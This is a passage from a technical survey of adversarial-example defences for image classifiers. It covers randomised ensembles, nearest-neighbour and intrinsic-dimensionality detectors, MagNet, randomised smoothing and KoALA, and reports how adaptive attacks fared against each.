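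Other methods work on the gradients or the training images. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes GAL as a method meant to reduce the overlap between the perturbations that fool each network. The paper also describes a procedure that trains each member on adversarial images made for the others. TRS ("transferability reduced ensemble") promotes both diverse gradients and smooth models. Smoothness matters because gradients that differ at the original image could still line up a short distance away if they change abruptly.

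Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences in 2020, including ADP and EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that compute with different numerical precision. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, say such ensembles fail because attacks often transfer between their members. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that if ADP reduced transfer, attacks built on a substitute model should fail, but that ADP's designers had not tried the paper's adaptive version of such an attack.

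Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), trains a single classifier to resist adversarial images made for other models. This suits a defender who expects transfer attacks. But an attacker who can compute gradients on the trained classifier does not need transfer, so resistance to transferred images is weak evidence of resistance to white-box attacks.

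### Specialists that reject on disagreement

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that attacked images from one class tend to end up in only a few wrong classes. They built an ensemble around this pattern:

1. Attack a network with FGSM and count how often images of each class receive each wrong label.
2. For each class, collect the most frequent wrong labels until they cover at least 80% of the errors. These labels form one subset, and all remaining classes form another.
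3. Train a specialist network on each subset, and a generalist on all classes. With ten classes, this gives up to 21 networks, and each class is known to exactly 11 of them.
4. If all 11 networks that know a class vote for it, average their probabilities. Otherwise, average the probabilities of all 21.
5. Reject the image if the highest average is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

A threshold of 0.5 works well because of step 4. When the vote is not unanimous, at least one of the 11 networks trained to recognise a class gives a higher probability to another class, so it gives this one at most 0.5. The other 10 give it at most 1 each, and the 10 networks not trained to recognise it give it zero. The average over all 21 networks therefore cannot exceed (10 + 0.5)/21 = 0.5.

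Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on images made with three attacks against a separate network. Most of the images it misclassified had a confidence below 0.5, so the system could reject them. An ordinary ensemble of five generalists needed a higher threshold, which also rejected more clean images. The specialist ensemble still rejected some clean images that a single network classified confidently, especially on CIFAR-10. A later version, in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks* (2020), also detected a large share of black-box adversarial images, and the paper reports that it made white-box attacks harder.

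However, the 2017 tests did not include an attacker who knew about the specialists. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested such an attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. For each image, they chose a target class at random and added up the losses of the generalist and every specialist that covered that class. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image they tried. All the relevant networks voted for the wrong class, so the system's confidence in the wrong answer was as high as possible.

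The ensemble did raise the average L2 perturbation by 81%, from 1.38 to 2.50. That is still small for MNIST, where the usual L∞ budget of 0.3 permits an L2 norm of up to 8.4. The specialists had been built around the common wrong labels for each class, but the attack was easier when it targeted one of those labels, with an average perturbation of only 1.86.

### Do weak defences add up?

He and colleagues also tested whether several weak defences together make a strong one. They began with feature squeezing, which combines colour reduction and smoothing. Their attack fooled the combined detector on every image. On MNIST, it needed an average perturbation of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone.

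On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination took a smaller perturbation than fooling colour reduction alone, 0.60 compared with 0.95. This is probably because the search used to attack colour reduction was poor, since an image that fools the pair should normally fool either part. The figures for all these attacks are upper limits on the perturbation an attacker needs.

The other combination used three CIFAR-10 detectors that different teams had designed independently. Two were trained networks, and the third measured how typical the classifier's internal values were when it processed the image. The system flagged an image if any of the three did. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average L2 perturbation of 0.11, and fooling it and all three detectors took 0.18.

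Transfer helps explain why the combination added so little. He and colleagues made images to evade each detector separately and then tried them on the other two:

| Images made to evade | Also evaded Gong | Also evaded Metzen | Also evaded Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | 21% | 18% | – |

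Feinman and colleagues' detector adds almost nothing to either of the other two, because most images that evade either of those also evade it. The other percentages are well below 100%, but an attacker who searched directly for a perturbation that evades all three could still find one.

These tests covered only three combinations. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three transformations are too few to cover all attacks, and proposes using many. It trains one classifier for each way of transforming the images and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Adding classifiers makes the attacker's search take more computation, but it helps against a fully informed attacker only if no small perturbation fools enough of them at once to change the combined answer.

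### Choosing a classifier at random

Moving target defence, an idea from computer security, keeps changing the system so that the attacker cannot prepare for a single version. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this idea to classifiers by treating the choice of network as a game. The defender first sets the probability of using each network. The attacker learns these probabilities and then picks the most damaging attack.

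For MNIST, they used three types of network and an FGSM attack on each with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the share of digits misclassified, with the last two columns calculated from their figures:

| Attack made for | Convolutional | Multilayer perceptron | Recurrent | Equal chances | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 52.5% | 98.0% | 75.9% | 75.5% | 70.8% |
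| Recurrent network | 25.4% | 61.9% | 90.4% | 59.2% | 70.8% |

If the defence picked each of the three networks with equal probability, the attacker would choose the attack made for the multilayer perceptron and succeed 75.5% of the time. The best mix uses the convolutional network for 27.4% of images, the perceptron for 6.1% and the recurrent network for 66.5%. All three attacks then succeed equally often, so knowing the probabilities does not help the attacker. This mix fails less often than the best single network, which fails 88.4% of the time, but its failure rate is still very high.

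On ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues chose at random among six well-known networks and tested this defence against universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Accuracy under attack was 42%, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone. However, random choice can do worse than the best single network if the probabilities are poorly chosen. With three adversarially trained MNIST networks, choosing each with equal probability gave an error rate of about 24%, compared with 20% for the best network alone. The figures for the strongest attack in that test come from only 20 images.

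The game includes only attacks that target one network at a time. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that with three to six known networks, an attacker may well find one image that fools them all. Choosing a network at random then makes no difference. The same paper notes that a system using only one network per image cannot detect attacks by checking whether the networks disagree.

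#### A randomised ensemble that misled AutoAttack

Choosing among classifiers at random can also mislead people testing a defence. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024), the researchers put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only the denoiser, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser hardly changed the image but masked the gradient. The researchers then combined three such systems into an ensemble and picked one at random for each prediction.

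They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. In this version, the classifiers behind the denoisers had already gone through adversarial training with a smaller budget of 2/255:

| Attack | One system | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Images made without the denoiser, then transferred | 15.2% | 18.2% |

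The denoiser stopped the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it got past the denoiser in the single system. But it compares the scores for slightly different images, and random switching between networks made those comparisons unreliable. The adaptive attack left out the denoiser, which works for the same reason as BPDA. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most 18.2%, about a fifth of AutoAttack's figure.

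Boytsov and colleagues also tested random choice without denoisers, using three adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Under PGD, the networks had average accuracies of 30% to 52%, depending on the training budget, while the randomised ensembles appeared to reach 64% to 67%. AutoAttack's version for random defences, which averages gradients over several draws, lowered this to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the networks' averages. This is expected because choosing one classifier at random gives the classifiers' average accuracy once the attack accounts for the randomness.

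### Mixing different kinds of defence

Classifiers with different defences may share fewer errors than similar networks. Rathbun and colleagues tested this by attacking eight defended or unusual classifiers on CIFAR-10 and trying the resulting images on the others. On average, only 21.62% of the images fooled another classifier too. Of the images made for a classifier that applies one random transformation, 0.8% fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches.

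They used this result to build GaME (game theoretic mixed experts). It extends the idea behind MTDeep in three ways: the defender can draw a group of classifiers that vote, the attacker can target two classifiers together, and the system can reject an image if labels tie for the most votes. A linear program then finds the best probabilities of drawing each group.

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, added a stronger classifier, which had been adversarially trained on images from a diffusion model. They ran 64 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 25 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They set the probabilities using 800 images per attack and tested on another 200. Their summary score is the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy:

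| System | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 83.15% | 47.25% |
| Best ensemble with equal chances | 77.25% | 45.10% |
| GaME with rejection | 88.55% | 56.60% |
| GaME with rejection, best attack chosen for each image | 76.00% | 46.75% |

On CIFAR-10, GaME with rejection was 18 points more robust than the best single defence but 7.2 points less accurate on clean images. Much of the advantage seems to come from rejection, because an attacked image counts as a success if GaME labels it correctly or rejects it, whereas the single classifier cannot reject images. On Tiny-ImageNet, GaME scored at most 49.30% when it had to give a label, only about two points more than the best single defence.

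The last row assumes an attacker who tries every available attack on each image and keeps the one most likely to succeed. GaME still beat ensembles that choose each classifier with equal probability, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test single defences this way, so it is unclear whether the mixture would beat the best single classifier here. A single classifier would probably lose less accuracy than the mixture, since the attack designed for it is usually already the strongest.

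They tested joint attacks only on pairs of defences, because the method worked poorly on larger groups. Another of their tests suggests how much a better attack can matter. They attacked an ensemble of undefended Tiny-ImageNet classifiers that could reject images. Their ordinary joint attack failed on 83% of images, but a version that pushed all the classifiers towards the same wrong label succeeded on every image.

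### Ensemble everything everywhere

An ensemble can also be built within a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, its middle layers may still respond to the dog. They therefore attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the outputs. The network also received each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

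Averaging the layers' logits would let an attacker win by giving one layer an extreme score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, called CrossMax, limits this:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the middle score or the k-th highest, and choose the class for which this is largest.

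Suppose two layers give "dog" and "car" logits of 2 and 0, and an attack makes a third give 0 and 10. Averaging gives 1.33 and 3.33, so "car" wins. After step 1, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). Step 2 changes nothing, since each class already has a highest score of 0. The middle scores are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins, matching the two unaffected layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also changed images in ways that looked like the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

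#### The re-evaluation and the reply

A first re-evaluation in November 2024 found near-zero robust accuracy, but its code contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image. Fort (2025) pointed out in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. The attack's designers acknowledged the mistake.

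They corrected it in February 2025 and joined forces with a second team that had tested the defence independently. This version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues), used the publicly released code and 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
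| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages layers, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average when generating the adversarial images caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. CrossMax had been masking the gradient, and images made without it still fooled the full defence. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques and conclude that gradients that make sense to people are not reliable evidence of robustness.

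Fort's note reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, under attacks that stayed within the budget. This may be compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, since they tested the weaker public version. Both figures are far below the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as errors. When Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong labels as the network. Two images are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a recognisable meaning. Not counting such attacks as errors would, at most, raise the measured robustness somewhat.

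### Where ensembles are useful

Averaging several networks' outputs usually improves clean accuracy, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan note, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. Choosing one network at random for each image gives only the average of the networks' clean accuracies, but it takes less compute than running them all.

Choosing randomly among several networks can make attacks much harder for someone who sees only the system's scores. In Boytsov and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced a single undefended network to 1% accuracy, but accuracy stayed at 76% when the system chose randomly among three such networks. White-box PGD reduced the same ensemble to 2%, so this protection depends on the attacker not having access to the networks. It also does little against attacks transferred from a good substitute model.

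Disagreement between classifiers is a useful warning when the attacker has targeted only one of them. An operator can send images the classifiers disagree on to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them, so false alarms do less harm. But agreement does not mean that an image is safe, as He and colleagues showed with images that all the classifiers mislabelled in the same way.

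## What can distance to known images or to the decision boundary reveal?

An adversarial image may look ordinary to a person and still lie in an unusual place relative to the training images. Proximity defences try to detect this by comparing the network's internal representations of the image and the training images, estimating the image's distance from natural images in general, or checking which classes surround it. Attackers who took these measures into account have evaded most of them, but the last approach also underlies randomised smoothing, which has a proof of robustness.

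### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the k training images most similar to a new image and returns their most common label. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) applied this search to every layer of a trained network in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN). They reasoned that an adversarial image is close to images of its true class at the input, since its pixels have hardly changed, but close to images of the wrong class at the output. Its neighbours must change somewhere in between, so the defender can look for that change.

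The defender trains the network in the usual way and stores each layer's output for every training image. A new image x then goes through four steps:

1. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose outputs are most similar to those of x.
2. For each class j, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is α(x, j).
3. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of legitimate images held out from training (750 for MNIST). The score p_j(x) is the share of calibration images whose count for their own correct class is at least α(x, j).
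4. Predict the class with the highest score. That score is the image's credibility.

Suppose the defender searches four layers and finds 300 neighbours, of which 280 have the label "6" and 20 have the label "5". The count for "6" is the number of neighbours with a different label, so it is 20. If only 60 of the 750 calibration images have a count of 20 or more, the credibility is 60/750, or 0.08. The credibility is low even though 93% of the neighbours have the label "6", because most legitimate images in this example have an even larger majority.

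Defenders can use credibility to limit how many legitimate images they reject. If they reject every image with a credibility below 0.1, they should lose at most about a tenth of legitimate images, provided those images resemble the calibration set. Softmax probabilities don't provide such a limit. When Papernot and McDaniel showed an MNIST network pictures of letters, which belong to none of its classes, the average softmax confidence was 33% and the average credibility was 6%.

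The method changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on unaltered images from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the underlying network and measured how many of the altered images each system classified correctly. BIM is an iterative version of FGSM.

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | With DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
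| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovered most of the Carlini–Wagner images, probably because that attack, at its lowest confidence setting, stops as soon as the network makes an error, so many neighbours still belong to the true class. BIM pushes images further, and DkNN misclassified most of them, though usually with low credibility.

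#### Explanations by example

The neighbours also help people understand a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel looked at a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. A well-known ImageNet network had labelled it "basketball", and earlier researchers had used it as an example of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players, mostly dressed in white against green backgrounds.

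This suggests that the ball contributed to the first label, though it does not rule out bias. A developer could use such a result to decide which training images to add or remove. Papernot and McDaniel also found several mistaken or ambiguous labels in the MNIST and SVHN test sets by examining images that DkNN classified "wrongly" with high credibility.

#### Attacking the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel tested an adaptive attack. It chose a training image from another class and altered the input until the two had similar outputs at the first layer the defence searches. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They argued that the successful images had changed so much that a person might also label them differently.

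However, matching one image at one layer is harder than an attacker needs it to be. The attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, whichever training images those are. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built an attack around this weaker requirement:

minimise over δ: Σ_i Σ_λ w_i · s(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ)

Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and the x_i are selected training images. The weight w_i is 1 for images of the wrong class the attacker wants and −1 for others. A training image either counts as a neighbour or does not, so the vote has no useful gradient. The attack replaces this all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve s, which is close to 0 for training images nearer than a typical neighbour distance η_λ and close to 1 for those further away.

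The attack was much stronger than the original one on MNIST. In the last column, the figures for attacks cover only the images that fooled DkNN:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Original adaptive attack, L∞ budget 0.2 | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, L∞ budget 0.2 | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Original adaptive attack, L2 norm about 3.4 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
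| Sitawarin and Wagner, L2 norm about 3.4 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

Accuracy reached zero at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Some L2 perturbations made digits ambiguous, for example by closing the top of a 4, but the L∞ perturbations usually did not noticeably change what the digit was. The attacker therefore does not have to change the image's meaning, although Papernot and McDaniel had hoped that this would be necessary.

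A credibility threshold of 0.1 still caught many of these adversarial images, but 28% passed at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. The threshold also lowered clean accuracy to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to raise the images' credibility, so these pass rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve. They still consider credibility a better warning sign than softmax confidence.

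Later attacks got around the missing gradient in other ways. *AdvKnn* (2019) trained a small network to imitate the neighbour vote, followed that network's gradient, and reports that credibility did not detect the resulting images. *ASK* (2021) introduced a loss based on the neighbours that lowered accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network further than either earlier attack, even after adversarial training. Training the network against the new attack helped, so DkNN still depends partly on adversarial training, the method it was supposed to replace.

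#### Searching one layer, or a billion images

The detector by Carrara and colleagues is simpler. According to the survey by Machado and colleagues, after the classifier labels an image, the detector searches for similar training images at a single hidden layer, which the designers chose by experiment. It scores how well the neighbours' labels support the prediction and discards the image if the score is too low. The survey lists no successful attack on this detector, but its designers tested it only against FGSM and L-BFGS. An attacker who knew the layer would have fewer neighbours to control than with DkNN, so there is little reason to expect this detector to be more resistant than DkNN.

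Searching a large training set can be practical. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that ran a fast approximate search over more than a billion images. The system averaged the neighbours' class probabilities instead of counting labels, and it improved robustness on ImageNet while keeping reasonable accuracy on clean images.

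### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The distances to the neighbours may be informative even without the neighbours' labels. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours, which indicates two dimensions. In a solid block, it takes in eight times as many, which indicates three.

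Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) extends this idea to irregular data. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

With three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the estimate is about 3.3. With distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, it is about 19. The estimate is high when the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the others.

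Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have high LID values. Natural images vary in relatively few ways, so they should lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A perturbation can change every pixel value and so move the image slightly off this surface, where its neighbours come from several parts of the surface. In one of their illustrations, a normal and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but the LID estimate was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

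To build a detector, Ma and colleagues took batches of 100 legitimate images and made an adversarial copy and a randomly noisy copy of each. They estimated the LID of every image at every layer, using its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in the legitimate batch. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted score, to separate the adversarial images from the other two kinds.

On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.82 for FGSM to 0.998 for a long-running version of BIM. It scored 0.989 on a Carlini–Wagner-type optimisation attack, compared with 0.938 for a detector that combined density estimates with a measure of the network's uncertainty. When trained only on FGSM images, the LID detector still scored 0.933 on the optimisation attack, which suggested that different attacks leave a similar trace.

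Ma and colleagues also added the LID score to the attack's loss to keep the score low. This attack failed on all 1,000 images from each dataset when the detector used every layer. They took the result as evidence of robustness, but the attack had no limit on the size of its perturbation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that such a failure means the search got stuck. The gradient gives a direction relative to the image's current neighbours, which change as the image moves.

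Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided the need for that gradient by ignoring the detector and running an ordinary attack on the classifier that aimed for high-confidence errors. With an L∞ budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), the attack reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images as legitimate. It accepted 98% of unaltered images, so it could barely tell the two apart.

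*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) found the same weakness with attackers who did not know about the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 89% of low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images but only 42% of images from EAD, a related attack that also limits the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). In most settings tested, it caught less than half of the CIFAR-10 images even when the defender had trained it on the same attack at the same confidence. Training on a mixture of confidence levels made detection worse. A high LID therefore seems to be a by-product of certain attacks at certain settings. Ma and colleagues had presented LID as a way to study adversarial images, not as a complete defence.

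### Distance from natural images

A LID detector needs adversarial images for training, so its performance depends on which attack the defender uses to generate them. MagNet avoids this by learning only from legitimate images. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then rebuilds it. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so the autoencoder learns to reproduce images like those it was trained on and should reproduce others less accurately.

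The reconstruction error, ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the rebuilt image, therefore estimates the distance from x to the set of natural images. Meng found two such detectors sufficient, one using the L1 norm and the other the L2 norm. Small perturbations may barely affect the error, so MagNet can also compare the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x), much as Feature Squeezing does for an image and its simplified copies.

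*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that MagNet works in two stages. The detector rejects images with large errors. A "reformer" then rebuilds the remaining images with an autoencoder before classification. This is meant to pull slightly perturbed images back towards natural ones. MagNet draws its autoencoders at random from a collection so that the attacker cannot know which ones will process the image.

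MagNet did well on Carlini–Wagner images at several confidence levels when the attacker was unaware of the defence. But *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against EAD in the same setting, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also evaded MagNet in 2017, despite its random choice of autoencoders.

#### MultiMagNet's random committee

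Machado and colleagues responded with MultiMagNet, which adds more randomness. It draws three, five, seven or nine autoencoders from a collection of ten, and each votes on whether the image is legitimate. If the majority accepts the image, one of the drawn autoencoders, chosen at random, rebuilds it for the classifier.

They compared the two defences on 2,000 legitimate images from each dataset and 2,000 adversarial versions, with a single random autoencoder standing in for MagNet. The figures are the percentage of images the detector classified correctly, averaged over 40 runs. Half the images were adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary.

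| Attack | MNIST: MagNet | MNIST: MultiMagNet | CIFAR-10: MagNet | CIFAR-10: MultiMagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.90% | 99.92% | 58.43% | 65.88% |
| BIM | 99.90% | 99.92% | 77.72% | 79.38% |
| DeepFool | 96.43% | 96.47% | 71.88% | 90.25% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.00% | 61.10% | 66.55% | 68.95% |

The committee's average was higher in every row, but the difference was often small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest benefit was against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 21 points for the single autoencoder and less than 5 for the committee. This suggests that some autoencoders were much worse than others and that voting reduced the effect of getting a bad one.

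Part of the improvement came from stricter thresholds. In most settings, MultiMagNet applied the lowest threshold in the committee to every member, which caught more adversarial images but raised more false alarms. Machado and colleagues also chose separate thresholds for each attack, using adversarial images made with that attack, though a real defender would not usually know which attack to expect.

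None of the four attacks targeted the autoencoders. Autoencoders have ordinary gradients, so an attacker who knows the collection could look for an image that most of them accept, just as attackers average over other random defences. The results therefore apply only to attackers unaware of MultiMagNet, and even then detection was unreliable on CIFAR-10.

### Which class surrounds the image?

Many attacks stop just after crossing the decision boundary, so most of the nearby points may still belong to the correct class. Region-based classification, by Cao and Gong, uses this. The defender draws a small box B(x, r) around the image, where r sets its size, and returns the class that fills most of the box:

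RC(x) = argmax_i A_i(B(x, r))

A_i is the volume of the part of the box where the network predicts class i. Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, but the defender can estimate it by classifying random points in the box. If the network classifies 700 of 1,000 random points around a suspect picture as "cat" and 300 as "dog", the defender labels the picture "cat", even if the network labels the picture itself "dog".

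The method needs no retraining and works well against images just across the decision boundary. An attacker who knows about it can look for an image further inside the wrong region, so that most of the box also gets the wrong label. Machado and colleagues list the defence as bypassed. The vote also gives no guarantee, because the majority label in the box around one image may differ from that around a slightly different image.

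### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a similar vote, but over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and this makes a guarantee possible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning class stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

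Here p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The guarantee holds because the noise around the original image and the noise around the altered image overlap heavily, which limits how far the vote can shift. In the worst case, a perturbation of L2 norm d changes the two probabilities to

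p_A′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and p_B′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ)

For d = 0.5, the leading class still has at least 61% of the vote and the runner-up at most 39%. They can tie only when d reaches 0.64. The proof does not use the network's gradients or assume any particular attack, so it holds whatever method the attacker uses.

The defender has to estimate p_A and p_B by classifying many noisy copies. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, and the system abstains if the vote is too close. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, a defender who accepts a 0.1% chance of error can only conclude that p_A is at least 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise would allow larger radii but also make the picture harder to classify.

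#### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained their network on noisy images and reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier, without training either further. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy of the image in one step. The classifier then labels the cleaned copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. This raised certified accuracy at the same radius to 71%, 14 points above the previous best result by any method.

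The noise has to match a level used to train the diffusion model. The defender uses the same noise formula as DiffPure, scaling the noisy image and picking the α for which √((1 − α)/α) equals the noise level on the model's scale. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual 0–1 scale has σ = 1 on the model's −1 to 1 scale, so α = 0.5.

Unlike diffusion purification, this method has a proof, because the theorem covers the whole network inside the vote, including the denoiser. An attacker may be able to manipulate the denoiser on some copies, but cannot change the overall vote by more than the formula allows.

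The certified perturbations are small. An L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. A certificate with this radius therefore covers L∞ perturbations only up to about 0.33/255, compared with the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Certificates are also slow to compute, since each one requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of the image. They suit users who need a guarantee against small changes and can wait for the answer.

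### KoALA: comparing two distances

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) proposes a detector that also comes with a theorem but needs only one pass through the network. It compares an image's features, the values just before the final layer, with a prototype for each class. On CIFAR-10, each prototype is the average of the features of that class's training images. The detector finds the nearest prototype under two distance measures and flags the image if the measures pick prototypes of different classes.

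Li and Shoukry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to detect small shifts across many features. It is Σ c_i · ln(c_i/p_i), where c is the prototype and p the image's features, both scaled to add up to 1. They use a second distance, which they call L0, to detect large changes to a few features. It counts the features that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference, 0.75 in their tests.

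They can disagree. For example, suppose an attack changes an image's features from the "cat" prototype, (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10), to (0.40, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45). The "dog" prototype is (0.30, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35).

| Prototype | KL divergence | Features that count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.68 | 2 |
| Dog | 0.13 | 4 |

The KL divergence gives "dog" and the count gives "cat", so the detector flags the image.

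The theorem states that a limited perturbation cannot make both distances favour the same wrong class if the prototypes of the two classes are far enough apart in at least one feature. It also assumes that both distances give the correct class for the clean image, and that the attack changes each feature by at most 3/16 of its original value. (The changes in the example are larger than this.)

In Li and Shoukry's tests with PGD at 2/255, the detector made no errors on the images that met the theorem's conditions. These made up 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images but only 510 of 5,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, where the classes were less well separated. An extended version, KoALA+, adds features that push the prototypes further apart. It has a reported recall of 97% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but this also counts attacked images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. The share of attacked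 images it actually flagged was lower:

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoALA+ | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| Feature Squeezing | 100% | 5% | 14% |
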